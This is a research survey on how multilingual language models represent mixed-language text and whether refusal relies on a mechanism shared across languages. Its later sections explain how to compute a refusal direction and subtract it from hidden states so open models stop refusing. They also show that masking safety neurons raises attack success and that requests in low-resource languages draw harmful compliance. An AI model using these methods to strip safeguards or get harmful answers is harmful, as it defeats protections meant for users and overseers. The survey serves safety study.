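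Those answers are harmless for now because the models often lose track of what the user wants. A better model will understand more of the requests and will then have to refuse them. The change from Grok-3 to its successor, Grok-4.3, gives some idea of what to expect. On the new requests in Amharic, deflections fell from 50 to 27 percent of responses, while refusals rose from 37 to 54 percent and harmful answers from 13 to 18 percent.

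## How do models represent language and meaning when languages are mixed?

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Igbo, researchers can't tell from its answer whether it misunderstood the request or understood it and complied anyway. They can get closer to the cause by examining the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer updates. They mostly find that the hidden states for an English word and its French translation start out quite different, become more alike in the middle layers, and diverge again near the end, when the model has to pick a word in one language.

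Tamo and colleagues compared models' internal representations of exam questions in English and five other languages. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between each English question and its translations rose sharply in the early layers, stayed level through the middle layers and fell in the final layers.

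The early layers are tied to the language of the input, the middle layers to concepts that languages largely share, and the late layers to the language of the output. Most researchers accept some version of this picture, but they disagree about whether the middle layers are neutral between languages or closer to English.

### A detour through English

The debate about current models grew out of an experiment on Llama 2, an old model whose training text was about 90 percent English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then the word "fleur" and a blank for the correct answer, 花, which is Chinese for "flower".

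They used the logit lens to estimate roughly what the model would write next if it stopped at an earlier layer. This method takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities and applies it to the hidden state at that earlier layer.

In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent, "flower", had any noticeable probability. "Flower" became likely around the middle. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern held across many words and all three sizes of Llama 2, although the prompts contained no English. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent.

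Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 work in a "concept space", where a state represents the idea of a flower, for example. They think this space lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, but they do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models take key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four newer models write whole sentences, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". In general, English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but much less often for grammatical words.

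When Gemma 2 wrote Mandarin sentences, 71 percent of the words passed through English, compared with 55 percent for Llama 3.1 and 41 percent for Aya 23, which was trained on data in 23 languages.

Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote about by adding steering vectors to the hidden states. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes the output in some direction. A vector for love, for example, is the hidden state for "love" minus the one for "hate". Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that the language of the vector shouldn't matter in a neutral space.

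This doesn't quite follow, because a model trained on far more English may represent most topics more precisely in English. An English vector would then work better even if the space weren't biased toward any language.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how internal features influenced one another when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, while language-specific features helped select the word. English still had a special status as something like the default output language.

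*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages developed shared representations even when the mixture had no English or no dominant language. English may therefore skew the shared representations in most models without being the reason they exist.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that English and Chinese were both prominent in the middle layers of a model that takes audio as input. The recordings and prompts were all in English, but only 52.6 percent of the words that the researchers read out of those layers were English, while 38.5 percent were Chinese. So much Chinese would be unexpected if the model worked purely in English. The idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once.

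Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Switching In-Context Learning for Cross-Lingual Transfer of Large Language Models*, argue that a model answers badly in other languages when its hidden translation into English fails. They gave Qwen3 worked examples that moved step by step from French, Korean or Yoruba into English, and told it to translate the question in the same way. Its accuracy in those languages was 76.8 percent, compared with 70.8 percent when the examples were entirely in English.

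The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence about the model's internal language. With a plain instruction to translate the question into English, the model already reached 74.5 percent. Without the instruction, the examples that moved towards English scored only 0.2 points higher than those that moved away from it.

### Different methods find different languages

The logit lens may itself exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states:

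- the logit lens
- the "tuned lens", which first adjusts each hidden state with a correction learned for that layer
- a statistical model that ignores words and estimates which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles

The exam questions were in ten languages, none of them English. In the later layers, the logit lens found far more English than the other two methods, which pointed more to the language of the question. The logit lens and the statistical model differed most clearly in moderately multilingual language models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, both methods found little English.

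Each method has a weakness. The logit lens can describe a state only through words the model might output, so a state that stands for a concept will look English if the nearest word is English. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it could instead hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The statistical model may confuse a language with its script or its usual subject matter. Nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is closest to it.

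They also expected instruction tuning to make the middle layers more English, since its data is less multilingual than pre-training data. But the tuning made little difference in the models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. If English-heavy post-training weakens refusals in other languages, it probably doesn't do so by making the model's internal language more English.

### The input language remains visible

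Models retain information about a text's language even where languages share concepts. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's language from its average hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. The classifier covered about 200 languages and scored between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 at every layer.

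They also compared sentences from the European Parliament that had the same meaning in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the middle of the network, at least 98 percent of the sentences were closer to their own language's average than to either of the others.

This is compatible with shared concepts, because a hidden state in this model has 2,048 numbers and can represent a meaning and a language at the same time. Schut and colleagues suggest that the two simply add up:

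state for "capital of Canada" ≈ Ottawa part + English part

state for "hoofdstad van Canada" ≈ Ottawa part + Dutch part

When researchers blended hidden states from two languages in different proportions, the models' accuracy stayed roughly between their accuracy in the two languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites similar evidence from activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In the cited experiments, researchers could change the concept and the language independently.

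The language part becomes more prominent in the later layers. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, studied the same small Llama model and one from the Qwen family. They looked for the direction along which hidden states varied most across translations of the same sentences. Languages formed loose clusters in the early layers and sharp ones in the last. In the final layer, a token's position along that direction alone was enough to tell two languages apart with 96 to 100 percent accuracy.

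They then gave Llama texts that started in English and switched to Chinese halfway. Its continuations scored 0.64 on an index where higher numbers mean more mixing. Shifting the hidden states along the language direction in the last two layers reduced this to 0.03, almost the same as for purely English texts. However, a slightly stronger shift could make the model repeat itself.

Surrounding text can also change how a model represents a sentence. Martins and Dunn tested sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). When they put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence in front, the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence moved towards the language of the added one. The shift was smallest in the first and last layers. In a prompt that mixes languages, the representation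 of each passage therefore probably depends partly on the language of the text before it.

Martins and Dunn also conclude that the model leans towards Spanish when a sentence could be either. This conclusion is less certain because their measure seems to fail in the last layer, where it places 97 percent of the clearly Portuguese test sentences closest to French.

### Features for a single language

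A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the hidden state as a combination of more recognisable features. *LangFIR* (2026), which uses autoencoders to find features for particular languages, gives the standard form. For a hidden state *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

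The first line calculates how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the hidden state from the active features. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild that state accurately with only a few features active at once, so each feature tends to correspond to something specific, such as a topic, a grammatical pattern or a language.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a large set of these autoencoders released by the Qwen team at Alibaba. For Qwen3-8B, an autoencoder turns each hidden state of 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 are active at a time. To find the features for Chinese, the team takes each feature's average activation on Chinese text and subtracts its average on all other languages. The features with the largest differences are the most specific to Chinese.

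*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that an autoencoder trained only on English represents other languages weakly and mixes their features up with English ones.

The Qwen team used its features to study a rare fault in which a model inserts a few words of Chinese into a reply that should contain none. The researchers aligned faulty replies at the first Chinese token and looked at the tokens before it. In all five models they tested, the average activation of the Chinese feature rose over those tokens and peaked at the switch to Chinese.

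They then subtracted the feature's direction from the hidden state just before the switch:

new state = old state − λ × feature direction

The larger they made λ, the fewer replies switched to Chinese. Subtracting the feature for an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

The researchers subtracted the Chinese feature in the final layer, just before the hidden state becomes a word, so this would be expected to make Chinese words less likely. The feature's gradual rise is more informative than the subtraction result, because it suggests that a drift towards Chinese begins before any Chinese appears. But the average covers only replies that did switch, so it doesn't show how often the feature rises without a switch.

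The team also trained models to keep the feature low when processing other languages. This cut the share of replies with unwanted Chinese from 0.81 to 0.22 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96 to 0.66 percent in Qwen3-8B. Unwanted Korean disappeared from the smaller model's replies and fell from 0.43 to 0.07 percent of the larger model's replies.

### Which language does a mixed question resemble?

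These features show a switch building up in text that a model writes. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) notes that there has been little work on how models represent mixed text that they read. The most detailed study of this in current chat models is *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). It compared four forms of each of 955 factual questions: the English original, a version in another language and two mixtures. The other language was Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Marathi, Spanish, Toba Batak or Urdu.

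The matrix language, which supplies the grammar, is English in one mixture and the non-English language in the other. The table shows the four forms of a question in English and Korean, with average results for ten models across all the languages. The score, out of 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Form | Example | Anchor bias | Answer score |
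|---|---|---|---|
| English | Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | Who wrote 오만과 편견? | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other grammar | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| Other language | 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요? | – | 6.7 |

Anchor bias measures whether a mixed question's hidden state is closer to that of its English version or its other-language version. Park and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens in a question at each layer, then take the cosine similarity between the mixed question's average and that of each unmixed version.

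These similarities need adjusting, because even unrelated questions have similar hidden states in most models. If μ is the average similarity between unrelated questions, the adjusted similarity is:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − μ) / (1 − μ)

Anchor bias is the mixed question's adjusted similarity to the English question minus its adjusted similarity to the other-language question. A positive result means the mixed question is closer to the English one.

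Suppose a mixed question has a similarity of 0.82 to the English version and 0.74 to the Korean one, and unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.60. The adjusted similarities are (0.82 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.55 and (0.74 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.35, so the anchor bias is 0.20.

The adjustment enlarges the raw difference of 0.08 by a factor of 2.5. In the real models, the similarity between unrelated questions averaged 0.79 to 0.98, so the adjustment would enlarge differences about 5 to 48 times. An anchor bias of 0.2 or 0.3 can therefore reflect a very small difference in the original hidden states.

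The figures are averages over the upper half of the layers. All ten models had a positive bias for questions with English grammar and a negative one for questions with the other language's grammar. Much of the negative average comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had a bias of −1.011. The other nine averaged −0.24. The gap between the two mixtures was small in the early layers and largest in the last 30 percent.

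Four of the models send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Park and colleagues examined this routing in three of the four and found the same pattern. Mixed questions activated experts more like those for the question in the language that supplied the grammar, whether that was English or the other language.

Average scores were 3.5 points lower than in plain English when mixed questions used English grammar, and 6.2 points lower when they used the other language's grammar. (The published drop for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B doesn't match its scores. Recalculating it makes the second average 6.0.) Models still scored higher on average on mixed questions with the other language's grammar than on questions entirely in that language, though three Qwen models did not. Adding English to a Korean question may therefore help a model, even if it still scores lower than in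 plain English.

### Grammar or simply more English words?

The two mixtures differed in their share of English as well as their grammar. English made up 59 percent of the tokens in questions with English grammar and 40 percent in the others. When Park and colleagues kept only questions that were 45 to 55 percent English, the gap in anchor bias between the mixtures shrank from 1.30 to 0.38 for Aya Expanse 8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 for Qwen3.5-9B. The remaining gap is too large to be chance, but more than two thirds of the original gap disappeared, so the share of English words probably matters more than the headline result suggests.

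Another test separated the effect of words from that of word order in the Korean examples. The researchers rescaled the bias so that plain English was +1 and plain Korean was −1, and averaged it over three models. English words in a Korean-like order scored +0.65, and Korean words in an English-like order scored −0.88. Changing the word order moved both scores closer to zero, but their signs still matched the language of the words.

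The effect doesn't depend on English, since it also appeared when Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese took its place. Script affects the size of the effect. In a test of 49 Hindi questions, the gap between the mixtures was 1.08 when the Hindi was in its own script and 3.74 when it was in Latin letters.

Individual languages did not all follow the average pattern. In all nine, mixed questions with English grammar were closer to English than those with the other language's grammar. But only for Chinese, French, Spanish and Urdu was each mixture closer to the language that supplied its grammar. For Hindi and Toba Batak, both mixtures were closer to English, and for Bengali, Korean and Marathi, both were closer to the other language.

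Park and colleagues suggest that answers get worse as the hidden state moves away from English. Across models and mixtures, higher anchor bias correlated with smaller losses (0.485). But the amount of English in the question could explain both, since models usually answer best in English.

Results for randomly mixed questions are also hard to reconcile with their explanation. When words switched language without regard to grammar, the average anchor bias was −0.026, almost exactly halfway between the two languages. Yet scores fell by 5.2 points, more than for questions with English grammar. Mixing can evidently make a question harder in ways that anchor bias doesn't measure.

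The study measures only how well models answer factual questions, not whether they obey planted commands or refuse harmful requests. A negative anchor bias is therefore not evidence that a model is easier to attack.

### Pulling a question back towards English

To test whether moving the hidden states would improve the answers, Park and colleagues developed a method called CANVAS. It first sorts the tokens of a mixed question by language and averages the hidden states of the English ones. In the last 30 percent of layers, it then blends this average into the hidden state of every token from the other language:

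new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × English average

α ranges from 0.05 to 0.75 and is higher for questions that are further from English. It averaged 0.45 for questions with English grammar and 0.61 for questions with the other language's grammar. The text of the question stays the same.

One Korean-framed question asked what year the Great Fire damaged the Süleymaniye Mosque. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2019 without CANVAS and 1660, the correct year, with it. On a Spanish-framed question, however, CANVAS changed the model's answer from 2018, which was correct, to 2017.

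CANVAS raised the average score of each of the 13 models in this test, and the gain was statistically significant for 11. Most gains were small. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 15.8 to 17.5 and Mixtral from 6.8 to 6.9. Qwen3.5-9B also improved slightly when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish, so CANVAS doesn't work only by encouraging English answers.

The improvement may not come from the English words in the question. In one comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score was 6.81 without CANVAS, 8.75 with it, and 8.65 with an English average taken from an unrelated question. Almost all of the gain remained without the question's own English words, perhaps because any push towards English helps.

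Even a push in a random direction raised the score to 8.18 in that comparison. In the study's main test of the same model, a random push barely changed the score, from 6.91 to 6.93. Until someone explains that difference, CANVAS is only modest evidence that distance from English causes the wrong answers.

### Reading other signals from mixed text

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests whether researchers can still tell from a model's hidden states if its answer is faithful to a passage when the text mixes languages. Singh trained simple classifiers to predict faithfulness from the hidden states using Hindi or English text, then tested them on Hindi text in which English replaced some of the nouns, verbs and other content words.

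On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained on Hindi scored 0.94 to 0.99 on the mixed text, and those trained on English scored 0.88 to 0.94. The Hindi-trained classifiers did better for all three models, which fits with Park and colleagues' findings, since Hindi supplied the mixed text's grammar and most of its words.

However, the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise an answer's language rather than its truthfulness. Singh labelled an answer as faithful if enough of its words matched a reference answer. By this standard, Llama 3.1 was faithful 86 percent of the time in English and 24 percent in both Hindi and the mixture, while Mistral was faithful less than 1 percent of the time in Hindi or the mixture. Such low rates suggest that some answers were correct but in the wrong language or script. If so, a classifier could score well by detecting the answer's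 language, which is easy to read from a model's hidden states.

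## Is refusal one internal mechanism shared across languages?

Researchers can make many open models stop refusing by removing a single direction from their hidden states. If they compute that direction from English requests, removing it also ends most refusals in German, Korean and Thai, so refusal in those languages must depend on something shared with English. It is less clear how much carries over to languages where a model rarely refuses, and there is very little evidence on requests that mix languages.

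### Finding the refusal direction and removing it

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, find it with a method that Arditi and colleagues had used on English. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt, and subtract:

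*r* = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmless requests have the states (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). Two harmful requests have the states (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). The refusal direction is then (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

To remove this direction, the researchers first scale it to a length of 1, which gives *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). They then work out how far each state extends along *r̂* and subtract that part:

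new state = old state − (*r̂* · old state) *r̂*

The harmful state (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along *r̂*, and subtracting it leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless state (2, 1) has a component of 2 along *r̂*, and subtracting it leaves the same point, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two requests. In a real model, the components at right angles to *r̂* stay the same, so the state still reflects what the request is about.

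A direction can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without affecting refusal. The harmful requests might be shorter, for example, and *r* would then mostly measure length. Removing *r* is a causal test because the model should keep refusing if *r* plays no part in refusal. Adding *r* to the hidden states is a second test, because the model should refuse more if *r* contributes to refusal.

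Removing a direction could also end refusals by damaging the model generally, so Wang and colleagues rejected any direction whose removal changed the probabilities of the answer's first word too much. From the rest, they chose the layer and position whose direction reduced refusals most when removed. Because an English direction works on English requests partly through this selection, its effect on requests in other languages is a better test of whether the mechanism is shared.

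### One direction for many languages

For that test, Wang and colleagues built *PolyRefuse*, a set of harmful and harmless English requests with machine translations into 13 other languages. They gave models 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the answers back into English and had a classifier label each one as refusal or compliance. The table shows compliance rates for five of the languages before any change to the models.

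| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The Yoruba figures may overstate the danger. The classifier had only two labels, so it may have counted confused answers as compliance, and the Yoruba translations were the least faithful of those the researchers checked.

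Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language, even Yoruba, where Gemma's compliance rose from 57 to 87 percent. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance to around 90 percent or more in the other "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model refuses reliably. But a direction derived from Yoruba transferred poorly to most languages.

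Adding a direction had the opposite effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports that adding an English direction fails in Arabic on every model tested, but one of its tables shows a gain for Arabic.

All three models in the table date from 2024. The test requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can't run it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

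### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in *PolyRefuse* with very little training text, so its results might have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied after Ivanova removed a direction taken from each language.

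| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |

Removing the English refusal direction ended nearly all the remaining refusals in every language, and removing the Belarusian one worked almost as well on English requests. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English requests and made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often.

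Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 25 to 72 percent in Belarusian and from 5 to 33 percent in English. The Tajik direction seems to be a weak version of the English one.

The explanation may be that the model refused too few requests to give a good estimate of refusal. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse before taking the average. If Ivanova also discarded these, few requests would have remained in Bashkir and Tajik, where Qwen refused only about one in ten. If Ivanova kept them all, the average would mostly describe requests that the model was willing to answer.

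The choice of layer may also matter. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The Bashkir and English directions were most alike around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions around layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at one fixed layer can therefore miss a signal that they share at different depths.

Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse in these languages when the refusal signal is strong enough, but requests in Bashkir don't reliably produce that signal.

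### Does the model fail to recognise harm?

Wang and colleagues compared the refusal directions from different languages by cosine similarity and found them nearly parallel, which is why one can replace another. They argue that models still comply with harmful requests in some languages because harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated there, which weakens the refusal signal.

Their measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance between its hidden state and those of other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless, and let *b* be the average distance to those of the opposite kind. The score is:

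silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The researchers average the score over all requests in a language.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
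| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But Llama and Qwen separate Yoruba better than German, even though Llama complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4 percent in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score. If so, the score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal. Ivanova's scores for the larger Qwen model fit the explanation better. They are 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and below 0.09 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

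Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They found that the harmful requests a model complied with had hidden states between the harmful and harmless clusters. They took the average difference between the hidden states of these requests and those of the requests the model refused, then subtracted it from the hidden states of the requests it had complied with. Compliance fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent across six languages and three models. So a hidden state's position along such a direction does affect refusal, but the six languages didn't include Yoruba.

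In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) dispute that poor recognition is the main problem. They extended *PolyRefuse* to 23 languages and tested the same three models, which on average refused 88 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44 percent in low-resource ones. They then computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its hidden state extended along that direction.

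The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses any request that extends more than 5 along *r̂*. It would refuse both harmful English requests, which extend 5.8 and 7. If harmful Swahili requests extend about 4 and harmless ones about 1, their scores would still distinguish them, but the model would answer them all. Aziz and colleagues call this an action failure because the information is present but doesn't lead to a refusal. When they added the direction artificially, many refusals returned, though low-resource languages needed more of it.

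That can't account for every failure. Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, but also 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so its refusals there had little to do with harm. A classifier decided when to add the direction. It had correctly flagged 68 percent of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, so in those cases adding the direction wasn't enough to make Qwen refuse. For Gemma the figure was 6 percent, and the classifier had missed nearly all the rest.

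### Requests that only look harmful

The harmless requests in *PolyRefuse* are ordinary tasks that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two by tone or vocabulary without recognising harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) therefore used harmless requests that sound dangerous. A question about how to kill a computer process would be one example.

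The table gives scores for a classifier trained on the hidden states of English requests and applied to nine other languages. The hidden states come from Qwen2.5 7B. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
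| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The English classifier worked nearly perfectly in every language tested when the harmless requests were ordinary, but it was barely better than chance in Amharic when they were harder. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

Poor translation could explain the effect, because a small mistake can erase the difference between killing a process and killing a person. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English. The Telugu and Vietnamese versions were about equally close to the original wording, but the classifier's score fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. Translation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although a check on overall wording could miss an error in the one word that makes a request harmful or harmless.

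The paper also describes both halves of the harder set as safe requests, which would leave nothing harmful to detect. That set, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the paper's numbers match, so the prompts were probably right and the description wrong. The harmful requests also changed between the two tests, so the drop does not come only from the choice of harmless ones.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. In low-resource languages, models appear to roughly separate harmful requests from harmless ones but lose the finer distinctions. The requests that models answered in the study by Aziz and colleagues were blatantly harmful, so a rough separation should have been enough to refuse them. A signal too weak to trigger refusal is therefore still a good explanation for those failures, unless the separation reflects style rather than harm.

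A third study suggests that recognising harm and producing a refusal are different steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. In a middle layer, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in every language (cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages). The change in hidden state accompanying a refusal was nearly at right angles to that direction at every layer, and it was largest in the late layers.

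The name "refusal direction" makes this difference easy to miss. Aziz and colleagues use nearly the same formula as Wang and colleagues but call the result a harmfulness direction, which is arguably a better name for an average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction may end refusals because later layers no longer receive the harm signal that normally triggers them. Wang and colleagues, however, describe their analysis as covering what happens after the model identifies harm.

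### How much do shared neurons explain?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for individual neurons that produce refusals in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They define a neuron as one row or column of the weights in a layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

They measured each neuron's importance by how much the model's output changed when they switched it off. In each layer they listed the top 3 percent for 802 harmful requests and the top 3 percent for 1,000 harmless ones, then crossed off the first list everything that was also on the second:

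safety neurons for Korean = top neurons on harmful Korean requests, minus top neurons on harmless Korean requests

shared safety neurons for Korean = safety neurons for Korean that are also safety neurons for English

Fewer than 0.3 percent of neurons were shared in this sense. The next table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose when the researchers masked (switched off) different groups of neurons. MultiJail is the set of requests Deng and colleagues built in 2023.

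| Model and requests | Random neurons | Shared safety neurons | All safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | +0.3 | +9.5 | +25.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | +1.0 | +11.9 | +32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 0.0 | +6.3 | +36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | +1.4 | +5.7 | +36.0 |

Shared safety neurons clearly matter, since masking random neurons did almost nothing. But masking the shared ones had at most 37 percent of the effect of masking all safety neurons, and about a sixth for Llama, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. The comparison is slightly uneven because the last column also includes English requests, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

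The shared neurons are a smaller group, so each one may still matter more than average. The effects of masking also don't simply add up, because other neurons may compensate when a few are missing. Even so, the results don't support the claim that refusal in other languages relies strictly on neurons shared with English. This definition also can't show whether English is special, because it counts only overlaps with English. Korean and Thai might share as many safety neurons with each other.

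Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often in languages with more shared safety neurons. This doesn't show that the neurons cause the difference. If a model refuses more harmful requests in one language, its responses to harmful and harmless requests differ more, so the method would probably find more safety neurons there.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with models that take both images and text in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. Masking a small set of safety neurons in Qwen3-VL 8B raised the average attack success rate over ten languages from 20 to 58 percent when the danger was mainly in the text. It had the same effect on multilingual mathematics test scores as masking random neurons, so the damage was fairly specific to safety. The safety neurons for different languages overlapped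 only moderately.

These neurons were in the feed-forward step of each layer, while Zhang and colleagues searched the attention step. Each group found important safety neurons where it looked, so neither set is likely to be the whole mechanism.

### Features that carry both safety and language

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) asked whether researchers can change a model's safety behaviour without also changing its language. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B risky questions about technology in eight languages, and used sparse autoencoders to split the models' hidden states into more recognisable features.

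For each layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer ("harm features"), the five that best predicted a safe answer or refusal ("harmless features") and the five that best identified the language. Each feature adds its own direction to the hidden state. For each safety feature, they found the language feature with the most similar direction, then averaged the five cosine similarities. A high average means that safety and language are entangled.

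In the late layers, the average for harm features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma. An experiment then tested whether this had consequences by switching off the five harm features while each model answered questions in Hindi.

| Model | Entanglement | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76% |
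| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95% |

Llama and Qwen gave far fewer harmful answers but also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma stayed in Hindi. That fits the entanglement scores, but Gemma's harmful answers also fell by the smallest proportion. Gemma may have stayed in Hindi partly because the five features had less influence on its output in general. The models that judged the answers were also told to count incoherent text as safe, so some of the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen may come from broken Hindi.

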